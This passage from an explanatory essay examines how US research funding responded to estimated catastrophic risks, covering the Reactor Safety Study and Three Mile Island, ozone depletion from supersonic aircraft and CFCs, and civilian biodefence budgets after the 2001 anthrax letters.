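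### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Intense criticism of the study led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis in 1977. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. They were confident that it greatly understated the uncertainty, which its summary put at a factor of five in either direction. They also found that the study team had evaded some valid criticisms and had written so unclearly that reviewers had trouble following its reasoning.

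Lewis nevertheless approved of the method. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, he said that his group had commended Rasmussen's team for a good try, and agreed that the findings might be right, although nobody could measure whether they were. An industry reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the risk estimate was most likely twelve times too high, but also that the error range was thirteen times too narrow. Both sides therefore agreed that the study had been overconfident.

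Early in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the study's summary and accepted that the original peer review had been inadequate. On 28 March a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the water supply that carried away its heat. A relief valve then stuck open, and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

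US plants had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. At the rate Rasmussen's team had estimated, one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, there was only a 2% chance of seeing one so soon. The accident is therefore evidence that the estimate was too low, though one event is not enough to tell by how much. But the accident was a small leak made worse by human error, a kind the team had ranked among the most important. This suggests that a mechanism-based estimate can be useful for finding weaknesses even if its overall probability is badly wrong. A later study by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission listed failures that the team had recognised poorly or not at all, including leaking pump seals and further causes that could disable several systems at once. It advised caution about any estimated rate of core damage below one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

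### Counting near misses

Lewis's group had also recommended studying precursors. The regulator set up a programme to do this in the summer of 1979, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). For the programme's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) searched the event reports that plant operators had filed between 1969 and 1979 for cases that had required a plant's safety systems to act or had disabled them.

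Analysts score each precursor by the chance that it would have led to core damage, given what had already gone wrong. In the invented plant, suppose that a pipe breaks and one pump fails to start, but the second pump works and prevents core damage. The second pump had a one in 100 chance of failing, so the event scores 0.01. To get an industry-wide rate, analysts can add up the scores and divide by the number of reactor-years. If one event scored 0.1 and twenty scored 0.001 each over 400 reactor-years, the total would be 0.12 and the rate 0.0003, or three in 10,000 per reactor-year. This method needs no past catastrophe, so it might also be useful for AI.

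The first report put the rate of severe core damage at 1.7 to 4.5 in 1,000 per reactor-year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. That is 34 to 90 times the 1975 estimate, although severe core damage can stop short of a full melt. Three events contributed most of the rate: Three Mile Island, an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California and a 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. One accident in 400 reactor-years is a rate of 2.5 in 1,000, so Three Mile Island alone could account for much of the estimate. The high rate made the report controversial within the industry.

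Precursor scores still depend on event trees, so an analyst who misses a shared cause will score an event too low. But precursors, unlike core melts, happen often enough for regulators to follow a trend. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1998) reported between one and thirteen of the more serious precursors a year over the previous decade, with an average of five, and 1997 was the first year without any.

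### What the government spent, and when

The table's figures up to 1971 come from Walker (1992), *Containing the Atom*, a history of nuclear regulation that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored, and cover research on ordinary water-cooled reactors. Those for 1975, 1981 and 1986 come from the National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* and cover all of the regulator's research, including smaller programmes on subjects such as waste. The 1978 figure is the most that the U.S. Congress authorised for that research. None of the figures is adjusted for inflation.

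| Period | Research ($ million a year) | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960s | over 30 | AEC leaves its accident update unpublished |
| 1968–71 | about 23 | Emergency cooling tests fail in late 1970 |
| 1975 | 52 | Hearings on emergency cooling, 1972–73 |
| 1978 | up to 148.9 | *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 |
| 1981 | 209 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 1986 | 108 | First precursor report, 1982 |

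Spending on reactor safety research fell in the late 1960s, partly because the Vietnam War and new social programmes were straining the federal budget. The budget office also asked why the research should keep growing when the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was licensing reactors it had judged safe. Minutes in the AEC's *Reactor Safety Research Subcommittee Meeting* (1971) show that officials expected spending on water-cooled reactors to drop eventually to about $5 million a year.

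In late 1970, researchers in Idaho electrically heated a model core nine inches long, let its cooling water escape through a break and injected emergency coolant. About 90% of the emergency coolant ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The model was crude, and a real core is 144 inches long, but nobody had predicted the result. The AEC tried to keep it quiet until *The Washington Post* reported it in May 1971. An AEC official told the Joint Committee that research needed another $30 million to $40 million, but the budget office offered $2 million.

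Opponents of nuclear power took up the issue, and the AEC held public hearings on emergency cooling from January 1972 to July 1973. The agency's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, then moved safety research into its own division, according to the Idaho National Laboratory. Spending reached $52 million in fiscal 1975, but officials had drawn up that budget before Rasmussen's draft appeared. The first large increase therefore came after a failed test and a public dispute, but before the risk estimate.

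The steeper rise after 1975 fits the legibility explanation better, since Rasmussen's team had just found core melts to be far more likely than officials had assumed. But most of the money did not go to the risks the team had identified as most important. The largest project was the Loss-of-Fluid Test, a small reactor in Idaho that the AEC had planned in the 1960s to study what happens when a large pipe breaks. Idaho received about 40% of the research budget in both 1975 and 1981, or roughly $21 million and $81 million. Research shifted to more complex accidents and melted cores mainly after Three Mile Island, although the team had already drawn attention to small leaks.

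The estimated death toll did not justify a large budget either. The team estimated about two deaths a year among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a reactor, compared with 4,200 from car accidents. At Gerrard and Barber's values for a life, preventing two deaths a year would justify spending $8 million to $16 million annually, before counting property damage. Uncertainty about the estimate could justify much more, but the case for research would then rest on that uncertainty rather than on the estimated deaths.

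Three Mile Island changed what the research covered more than how much was spent on it. The 1981 budget was 40% above the amount authorised for 1978, but prices had risen by about 30%, so the real increase was less than 10%. Spending then halved by 1986, even though the first precursor report had put the risk far above the 1975 estimate. Part of the fall came from the end of the Idaho test project, much as NASA's planetary defence budget will shrink once NEO Surveyor is finished. Spending on risk assessment research doubled over the same years, so the accident and the precursor work may have influenced how the regulator divided a smaller budget.

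### A promoter's reasons to pay

Until 1975 the AEC was legally required to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, so it had its own reasons to pay for safety research. It needed evidence to defend its licences, and the government would have to pay claims after a disaster. Reactor manufacturers thought their designs were safe enough and that the AEC should pay to answer the questions it had raised. The AEC's leaders also hoped the *Reactor Safety Study* would supersede WASH-740. One commissioner, James Ramey, said of the new study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

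The same desire to promote nuclear power also led the AEC to cut research on the safety of existing reactors. Its highest civilian priority was the breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses, and Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development, made the cuts to pay for work on the breeder's safety. According to the Idaho National Laboratory, the regulatory staff could do little about it because they had no research budget of their own. After Congress split the AEC and gave its regulators a separate agency, their research budget quadrupled in six years.

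The promotion of nuclear power explains why the laboratories and the test reactor existed before anyone could estimate the risk, but the growth of the 1970s owed more to opponents who used the failed cooling tests to challenge licences, and to a regulator that no longer had to compete with the breeder reactor for money. No industry needs to show that asteroids or volcanoes are safe, and there are no licensing hearings where opponents can demand the evidence.

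## Ozone depletion: research funded on a chemical prediction

In the early 1970s, scientists who worried about the ozone layer were predicting a harm that nobody had observed. They based the prediction on chemical reactions whose speeds scientists could measure in the laboratory. They had no failures to count, unlike reactor engineers, who could estimate the risk of a disaster from how often pumps and valves fail. The US government and the chemical industry paid for research on the problem for more than a decade before anyone reported serious damage.

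Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and harm plants and animals. Sunlight makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which then join other oxygen molecules. Ozone turns back into ordinary oxygen when it reacts with a single oxygen atom. The total stays steady when production matches destruction, so anything that speeds up destruction leaves less ozone.

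### Exhaust from supersonic aircraft

In the late 1960s the US government was paying for two prototypes of a supersonic airliner, the SST, and expected manufacturers to sell at least 500. The aircraft would cruise in the stratosphere, about 20 kilometres up. Opponents objected mainly to the cost and the sonic booms. In 1970 a study group sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how much nitrogen oxide the exhaust would add and concluded that it was too little to matter. *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991) describes a March 1971 meeting at which experts voted heavily against a motion that the effect on ozone should not be neglected.

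Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the experts were wrong. As Johnston (1971), in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, explained, a trace of nitrogen oxide can destroy a great deal of ozone because the reactions do not use it up:

1. Nitric oxide takes an atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves nitrogen dioxide and ordinary oxygen (NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂).
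2. The nitrogen dioxide meets a single oxygen atom and gives up its extra atom, which leaves nitric oxide and ordinary oxygen (NO₂ + O → NO + O₂).

This cycle turns one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The nitric oxide is a catalyst, because it comes out unchanged and can react again. Some rounds cause no net loss of ozone, because sunlight splits the nitrogen dioxide before the second step and the freed oxygen atom makes new ozone. The total loss depends on how fast each reaction runs, which chemists had been measuring for about 50 years.

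Johnston calculated that a fleet of 500 aircraft would reduce ozone worldwide by 3% to 23%, depending on how far the exhaust spread above and below cruising height. The loss might reach half where traffic was heaviest. He assumed emissions only about a third as high as the engine maker's estimate. He also listed reasons the loss might be smaller, including cleaner engines and faster conversion of nitrogen oxides into less reactive nitric acid.

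### Chlorine from spray cans

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a similar argument about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to use but also meant that nothing near the ground removed them. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would slowly drift up to between 20 and 40 kilometres, where ultraviolet light is strong enough to break off a chlorine atom. Chlorine then acts as a catalyst too:

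1. A chlorine atom takes an atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂).
2. The chlorine monoxide gives that atom to a single oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂).

The cycle stops when the chlorine ends up in a less reactive compound, such as hydrogen chloride, but further reactions can release it again. *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a report by the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, estimated that chlorine is three times as destructive as nitrogen oxides, molecule for molecule.

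Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs stay in the air for 40 to 150 years, so even at constant production their concentration would rise to 10 to 30 times its level at the time. The task force calculated that past releases had probably cut ozone by 0.5% to 1%, and that releases at the 1972 rate would eventually cut it by about 7%. Ozone would keep declining for about a decade after all releases stopped and might take a century or more to recover, so waiting for visible damage would lead to much more damage.

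Molina and Rowland made the discovery with money from an Atomic Energy Commission contract meant for basic research in radiochemistry.

### Testing a harm too small to see

Measurements of ozone showed no clear sign of a hazard, but they could not rule one out. According to the task force, ozone over the northern hemisphere had risen by 5% to 10% between 1955 and 1970 and then fallen by 1% or 2%, probably for natural reasons. Scientists would need to see an average fall of 5% to 10%, lasting several years, before they could blame human activity. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Summary of Recent Research Results* (1981) reported that two industry-funded groups of statisticians had found a slight rise in ozone over the 1970s that could have been chance.

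Scientists could check the prediction one step at a time. By 1975 they had found CFCs in the air in about the quantities that factories had released, and had detected one of them in the stratosphere. The task force listed about a dozen reactions whose speeds laboratories needed to measure, or measure more accurately. It also named two discoveries that could overturn the prediction: an unknown process that removes chlorine from the stratosphere, or so much natural chlorine there that the CFCs hardly mattered. Funders could therefore see what the research was meant to find out.

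The predictions still changed. Nitrogen oxides destroy ozone high in the stratosphere but help to make it lower down, through the reactions that produce city smog, so whether aircraft do harm depends on the altitude of the changeover. New laboratory measurements in the late 1970s raised the calculated changeover above 20 kilometres, and the predicted effect of supersonic aircraft changed from a loss of ozone to a gain. In a NASA assessment, Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues concluded that 100 advanced supersonic aircraft would increase total ozone by 0.03% to 0.12%. Chemists then repeated the measurements with better methods, which brought the calculated changeover back down to between 12 and 14 kilometres, and from 1980 the calculations showed a loss again.

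### Who paid for the research

Congress cancelled the SST in 1971, against the wishes of the Nixon administration. According to Lambright's *NASA and the Environment* (2005), the Department of Transportation could salvage only a research effort, the Climatic Impact Assessment Program. Congress gave the department the job that autumn, with a deadline at the end of 1974. Britain and France, which were building the supersonic Concorde, ran their own research programmes (Douglass, Carroll and colleagues, *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*, 1991).

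The American programme spent about $1 million studying how more ultraviolet light and a changed climate would affect living things. The department's stratospheric research still cost $2.8 million in fiscal 1975, when the programme was closing down. Time's *Pre-Mortem on the SST* (1974) reported that an MIT team working for the department had found the fears of 1971 justified. A model the programme supported estimated a worldwide ozone loss of 12%, close to the middle of Johnston's range. The programme recommended engines that emit one-sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide. Its researchers also worked out in 1973 that chlorine could destroy ozone catalytically, and Johnston and colleagues credit this work with some of the concepts Molina and Rowland used.

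Congress held hearings on CFCs in December 1974. Senator Frank Moss, who chaired NASA's oversight committee, said the theory pointed to a real problem but had little experimental evidence behind it, and that perhaps no more than a hundred people in the world worked on upper-atmosphere chemistry. In June 1975 Congress directed NASA to carry out a comprehensive programme of upper-atmosphere research and monitoring. The table shows NASA's spending, excluding satellites and not adjusted for inflation. The figures for 1975 come from the task force, and those for later years from Lambright.

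| Fiscal year | NASA research ($ million a year) | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 6.9 | CFC theory published; no ozone loss observed |
| 1976 | 7.5 | Task force predicts an eventual 7% loss |
| 1977 | 11.6 | National Research Council finds the concern legitimate |
| Early 1980s | 20–30 | Ozone measurements show no significant change |

In its first year, the new mandate added little to NASA's existing spending, though the figures for 1975 and 1976 may not cover exactly the same work. Federal agencies together spent $14.2 million on relevant research in 1975. The task force attributed this spending mainly to the "fortuitous coexistence" of NASA's Space Shuttle studies, the Transportation Department's programme and basic research at many agencies. The CFC theory had appeared too late to influence that year's budget. By the early 1980s, NASA's research budget had roughly doubled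 after adjusting for inflation.

Chemical companies had started their own fund before the theory existed. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), an industry summary, dates it to July 1972, when the manufacturer Du Pont invited other CFC makers to a seminar. Du Pont argued that the industry was releasing almost a billion pounds of the gases a year and that it would be prudent to learn where they went. The companies expanded the programme considerably after 1974 and had committed $16.9 million to research projects by June 1985. The largest share, $5.4 million, was for atmospheric measurements. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Recent Research Results and Future Directions* (1986) put planned spending for 1986 at $1.8 million, less than a tenth of what NASA had been spending each year.

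### The hole that the models missed

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that CFCs were destroying much of the ozone over Antarctica each southern spring. Farman had first seen losses of more than 20% in 1982 but had distrusted his own data. NASA's satellite had recorded the same losses, but NASA scientists dismissed the readings as instrument errors because the models predicted a gradual decline. According to Lambright, Farman wrote to them to compare results and got no reply. When NASA mapped the satellite data, it found that the hole was as large as the continental United States.

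Even in January 1986, a NASA assessment reported that models predicted a worldwide ozone loss of only 5% to 8% by the end of the twenty-first century, and at most 14% near the poles. In 1987 an expedition found the chemistry that the models lacked. Chlorine over Antarctica is mostly held in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which react on the surface of cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that attacks ozone. The particles also trap nitrogen oxides, which would otherwise help keep the chlorine inactive.

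The industry's fund had already paid for research related to this chemistry. In projects that began in 1975 and 1976, it paid J. W. Birks of the University of Illinois to study several reactions, including the one between those two compounds, on walls coated with sulphuric acid. He found that reaction too slow to matter in the stratosphere, but he had not tested it on polar cloud particles. Another project, from 1984, was to study the reaction between the gases in large chambers, because the researchers regarded reactions on the walls as interference. Surface reactions of this kind were already destroying ozone over Antarctica.

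Molina and Rowland correctly identified chlorofluorocarbons as a cause of ozone loss, but the models were badly wrong about how fast and where it would happen. As with reactors, an estimate built from a mechanism can miss whatever the analysts leave out. Still, the earlier funding had paid for the satellite that mapped the ozone hole and for scientists who could explain it within about two years.

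### What the record ties to the money

The fight over the SST has the clearest link to research funding, because the Transportation Department's programme grew directly out of it. The programme began after Congress cancelled the American fleet that Johnston was worried about. If expected harm had set the budget, the cancellation should have weakened the case for research. A defender of the legibility explanation could reply that other countries were still building supersonic aircraft and that American companies might try again.

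The evidence that NASA was looking for work after the Apollo Moon landings is weaker. A senator urged the agency to take up ozone research in 1971, but it did not become strongly involved. Its interest grew after a 1973 report found that the Space Shuttle would release chlorine into the stratosphere. Staff at the Johnson Space Center tried to suppress the finding, but NASA headquarters overruled them. A NASA memo from late 1974 gives the chlorine problem as the reason the agency wanted to lead the federal effort. The Shuttle was NASA's main programme after Apollo, so the agency was protecting its future, which is different from searching for a new mission. Such a search is clear only in the early 1980s, when NASA's head, James Beggs, wanted large new projects and proposed a worldwide environmental programme that other agencies saw as empire-building.

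NASA's motives also explain why it got the money better than they explain why the research was funded at all. The Atomic Energy Commission was eager to lead the research, and the weather and ocean agency NOAA lobbied Congress for the role. If NASA had stayed out, one of them would probably have run the programme. NASA's interest may have made the programme last longer, since the agency insisted on continuing research rather than a project with an end date like the Transportation Department's.

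The chemical industry, with sales that Lambright puts at $8 billion at stake, wanted the government to wait for research results before regulating, and so did President Ford's administration. Lambright writes that politicians of both parties found it much easier to agree on research than on regulation, so some of the support for the NASA programme probably came from people who wanted to delay regulation. But the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before the research had settled much, and the research budget kept growing. It grew even under President Reagan, whose administration opposed further regulation but regarded basic research as the government's job.

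None of these interests would have produced a programme on CFCs without the prediction. Congress gave NASA its mandate within a year of Molina and Rowland's paper, when there was no rate of past events and no observed damage. Calling the paper a shock because it alarmed the press and the public would make a risk estimate one of the causes in the institutional explanation. In the early 1980s NASA was spending six to nine times as much on the upper atmosphere as it spent looking for asteroids in 2008, even before adjusting for inflation, although only asteroid impacts had a historical rate.

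## Bioterrorism: large budgets after one small attack

Nobody can measure how likely a person is to attack a city with smallpox, whereas chemists could measure how fast chlorine destroys the ozone layer. In the autumn of 2001, anthrax spores posted to news organisations and US senators killed five people and led thousands to take antibiotics as a precaution. By fiscal 2003, the US government's yearly spending on civilian biodefence research had grown from $135 million to $1.9 billion.

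### A record too short to give a rate

Terrorists had tried biological weapons before, with little success. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, which made about 750 people ill and killed nobody. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had spent four years trying to produce two disease agents. *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (Leitenberg, 2005), a study for the US Army War College, reports that the group never obtained a virulent strain and apparently could not work properly with the strains it had. Al-Qaida also wanted such weapons, but it seems not to have begun laboratory work before US forces occupied Afghanistan.

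The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, were the only fatal biological attack by terrorists in the United States in the fifty years to 2025. A simple count therefore gives one attack every fifty years and an average of one death every ten years. But at 95% confidence, a single attack in fifty years is compatible with any average interval from about nine years to about 2,000 years. If such attacks came every nine years on average, a fifty-year record would still contain one or none about 2.5% of the time. If they came every 2,000 years, it would contain at least one about 2.5% of the time.

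Even that wide range depends on the rate staying constant from year to year. That is a reasonable assumption for asteroids, but terrorists learn from each other's failures and respond to defences. A group that reads about a new smallpox vaccine may choose plague instead. Failed attempts also add little to the estimate. Reactor engineers can score a near miss because they know roughly how often the remaining pump would have failed, but nobody knows how close Aum Shinrikyo came to a working weapon.

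The right reference class depends on who sent the letters. Leitenberg warned in 2005 that the letters would be little evidence about foreign terrorists until investigators had identified the culprit and excluded any link to the US biodefence programme. In 2010 the Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, so the case never went to trial. If the department was right, the relevant class is people with access to such laboratories, and the government's response to the letters increased their number.

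Terrorists have never used a genetically engineered pathogen, so there is no record for the weapons that might do the most harm. The first federal risk assessment, in 2006, covered 27 natural pathogens and one engineered one, an anthrax strain resistant to several drugs. *U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight of Biological Research at NBACC* (2019), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, reports that officials planned to add others, including agents that a laboratory might synthesise from scratch. Despite the missing record, the Defense Department planned to spend more than $1.5 billion between 2006 and 2010 on treatments for advanced threats such as genetically engineered bacteria, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*.

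### What the government spent, and on what

The Center compiled yearly figures from budget documents. The table leaves out the Defense Department, much of whose spending protects soldiers. The amounts are in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and those for the Department of Homeland Security are partly estimates. The stockpile column includes emergency money for smallpox in 2002 and 2003. "Other" includes hospitals, state health departments and mail safety.

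| Fiscal year | Research | Stockpile | Project BioShield | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 135 | 51 | 0 | 407 | 593 |
| 2002 | 502 | 1,157 | 0 | 2,265 | 3,924 |
| 2003 | 1,934 | 498 | 0 | 2,119 | 4,551 |
| 2004 | 2,321 | 398 | 885 | 2,356 | 5,960 |
| 2005 | 2,368 | 467 | 2,469 | 2,870 | 8,174 |
| 2006 | 2,156 | 524 | 0 | 2,363 | 5,043 |

Spending on purchases and emergency preparation rose first, and research spending caught up a year later. Almost half of the research money in 2003 was for buildings, mainly laboratories.

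Most of the research growth went to NIAID, the infectious-disease institute at NIH. Its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $187 million in 2002, $1,162 million in 2003 and $1,658 million in 2005, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). The institute attributed the increase to both the anthrax letters, which killed five people, and the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 and involved no biological weapon.

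The NIAID case also shows the order in which officials made their decisions. The Bush administration had decided that some agency would get the new research money, and NIH was one of three candidates, along with the Defense Department and Homeland Security. The expert panels that wrote the institute's research agenda began meeting in February 2002, the month in which President Bush sent Congress his 2003 budget. That budget already contained the $1.5 billion increase that the institute's director described in *Expanded Biodefense Role for the National Institutes of Health* (Fauci, 2002). The shock therefore produced the money before the White House chose a host agency, whereas a simple version of the institutional explanation would predict that a suitable host brought in the money.

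Funding for the programme was stable once it had laboratories and grant holders. Most of the money for the 2005 influenza plan was gone within a year or two, but civilian biodefence research stayed above $2 billion a year through 2007.

Project BioShield paid for products rather than research. Companies had no commercial reason to develop a smallpox drug, so the government guaranteed to buy one. Congress set aside $5.593 billion in advance, to be spent between 2004 and 2013. In the first contract, in November 2004, the government agreed to pay VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine within three years (Congressional Research Service, 2006). It cancelled the contract in December 2006. By 2014, the health department had committed about $3.3 billion to products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism, radiation and nerve agents, and Congress had withdrawn or moved $2.3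 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2014). BioShield then lost its long-term funding guarantee, and the administration asked for $250 million for 2014 alone (Sell and Watson, 2013, *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*).

Much of the research funding continued into 2026, even though NIAID's leaders had dropped biodefence as a separate priority. Adjusted for inflation, the institute's roughly $2.2 billion for dangerous pathogens and related threats was less than its 2005 biodefence budget, though the two categories do not match exactly. If the planned transfer to the Department of War goes ahead, the military will take over part of a programme that the White House gave to civilian scientists in 2002.

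### A risk model that came after the money

In April 2004 Bush ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess biological threats every two years to guide investment in biodefence. The department completed its first assessment in 2006. By then the government had allocated about $28 billion to civilian biodefence over six fiscal years. In the foreword to Leitenberg's study, Douglas Lovelace, who directed the Army institute that published it, wrote that the spending had taken place "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis".

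The assessment used event trees, as Rasmussen's reactor study had. Dozens of weapons experts gave subjective probabilities for each step in an attack, such as choosing a pathogen, acquiring it and selecting a target, and analysts multiplied them. Unlike pump failures, most of these steps had no historical record from which to calculate a rate. The analysts used computer models of how disease spreads to estimate the number of victims, and the department ranked the pathogens by risk.

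A National Research Council committee reviewed the work in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected mainly to treating an attacker's decisions as random events, and argued that their probabilities should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

The objection matters because attackers can see defences. Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a group would attack an airport and a 10% chance that it would attack a stadium. An attack would kill 1,000 people at the airport or 800 at the stadium, so the expected death toll is 980. The government then installs detectors that would cut the airport toll to 100. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 800 = 170, and the detectors seem to save 810 lives. But a group that notices the detectors will attack the stadium and kill 800 people, so they actually save 180.

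*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written entirely by committee members, also used the 2001 hijackings as an analogy. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaida choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing aircraft as the weapon, and multiplying the two would have made the danger look insignificant. This argument is weaker, because any single plot is unlikely in advance, and a model that adds up enough plots can still produce a large total. The disease models had a more basic problem. According to the paper, the models needed inputs that nobody had measured for any pathogen on the list, including anthrax, which made the results look more precise than they were.

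The committee suggested models that work out which attack would best serve the terrorists' aims, given the defences they can see. The Department of Homeland Security's *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008) replied that these models assume an attacker knows which choices would do the most harm, which even the US government, with its elaborate simulations, cannot always predict. The department also said that its experts had considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities, and that a simpler method had confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings.

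Aum Shinrikyo's four wasted years support the department on the first point, because they show that real attackers make bad choices. But the committee's criticism matters more for a research budget. While fixed probabilities may be good enough to rank today's dangers, someone deciding whether to pay for a vaccine needs to know how much danger would remain afterwards, which depends on what attackers would do instead.

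The assessment could not be used to decide how much to spend on biodefence as a whole either, because it compared pathogens only with one another. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out, it did not show how bioterrorism ranked against other infectious diseases or other kinds of terrorism. Total spending changed little after the assessment. Sell and Watson put civilian biodefence, excluding BioShield, at $5.8 billion in 2006 and between $5.4 billion and $6.0 billion in every year from 2007 to 2013. Their totals are higher than those in the table because they count some Defense Department programmes as civilian.

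### Acting out an attack that has not happened

Officials could also think about a catastrophe with no record by assuming that it had happened and acting out the consequences. The anthropologist Stephen Collier calls this "enactment". In *Enacting catastrophe* (2008), he traces it from US civil defence planning for nuclear war in the late 1940s, through the modelling of natural hazards in the 1960s and 1970s, to terrorism risk assessments and proposals to use them in dividing up federal money.

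Planners start with an imagined event, such as the release of smallpox in one city. They estimate daily cases and compare them with the available hospital beds and vaccine doses. If the vaccine runs out on the tenth day, they have found a weakness that money could fix. They don't have to estimate how likely the release is. The sociologist Andrew Lakoff argues that governments turn to this kind of preparation when insurance methods fail. In *Preparing for the Next Emergency* (2007), he writes that preparedness deals with events whose probability "is not calculable" but whose consequences could be catastrophic.

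Hazard modellers also simulate storms and earthquakes, but they can weight each one by how often similar events have happened and so calculate an expected loss. No such weights exist for terrorism. Planners can therefore use a simulation to learn what would go wrong in a given attack, but not to judge whether the attack is worth preparing for.

The best-known biological example is Dark Winter, an exercise held at an air force base near Washington in June 2001, three months before the hijackings. Former senior officials played members of the National Security Council during a smallpox attack on three states. The simulated epidemic reached 16,000 people in 25 states within twelve days, and the players could not stop it, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002). The inputs for modelling the epidemic were fictional, according to the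 organisers' description, the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* (2001).

Lakoff's *Unprepared* describes such exercises as part of an effort by biodefence advocates to convince officials of a threat whose likelihood was difficult or impossible to assess. Vaccination had wiped out smallpox in nature by 1980, and no terrorist had ever used it, yet Congress provided $512 million in emergency smallpox money in 2002. Congress acted only after the anthrax letters, so the exercise alone did not produce that money. But people who had already rehearsed a smallpox attack had something specific to ask for when the money became available.

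The method later became official policy. In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Lakoff describes how Homeland Security chose 15 disaster scenarios, including an anthrax attack, an influenza pandemic and a nuclear explosion, and used them to list the tasks agencies would have to perform. The department called the scenarios the foundation of a "risk-based approach", but it had chosen them for plausibility and scale, not probability. The tenth was a major hurricane, and when Hurricane Katrina struck the following year, the government's response failed badly. Identifying a weakness through a scenario did not ensure that anyone fixed it.

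Acting out an attack can also direct attention to the wrong events. Leitenberg examined several exercises and found that many relied on repeated releases of plague or smallpox as a fine spray. He judged that producing such sprays was far beyond the abilities of any terrorist group known at the time. Exercises that begin with the release leave out the earlier steps, where Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida had failed.

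### How large a reduction would pay for the programme

Break-even analysis works backwards from the cost. Instead of estimating the risk, an analyst calculates how much a programme would have to reduce it to be worthwhile. If an attack would cause a loss of $10 trillion and a programme costs $1 billion a year, the programme pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the attack by at least

$1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

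US agencies have used this method to justify homeland security rules whose benefits they could not estimate. When it is applied to the $2.2 billion for civilian biodefence research in 2006, the result depends heavily on the size of the attack the analyst assumes. At $4 million to $8 million a life, the values Gerrard and Barber used, an attack that killed a million people would cost $4 trillion to $8 trillion. The research would be worthwhile if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by between 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 1,900. An attack that killed five people would cost $20 million to $40 million, so the research would have to prevent between 54 and 108 such attacks every year.

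How hard it is to cut the yearly chance of a $10 trillion attack by 1 in 10,000 depends on how large that chance is, which the analysis was meant to avoid estimating. If it is 1 in 100, a programme need only remove a hundredth of it. If it is 1 in 20,000, even eliminating the risk would not justify $1 billion a year. Break-even analysis therefore still requires a judgement about whether the risk exceeds some threshold, though this is often easier than estimating the risk precisely. The method also cannot rank $10 trillion disasters, because it applies equally well to all of them.

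It also assumes that the programme reduces the risk. By 2008 the government had committed about $1.9 billion to building or improving at least 20 high-containment laboratories, where scientists work with dangerous pathogens. More people therefore gained the kind of access to these pathogens that Ivins had. If that made a deliberate or accidental release more likely, part of the spending increased the risk it was meant to reduce.

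### Critics of the budget and the case for it

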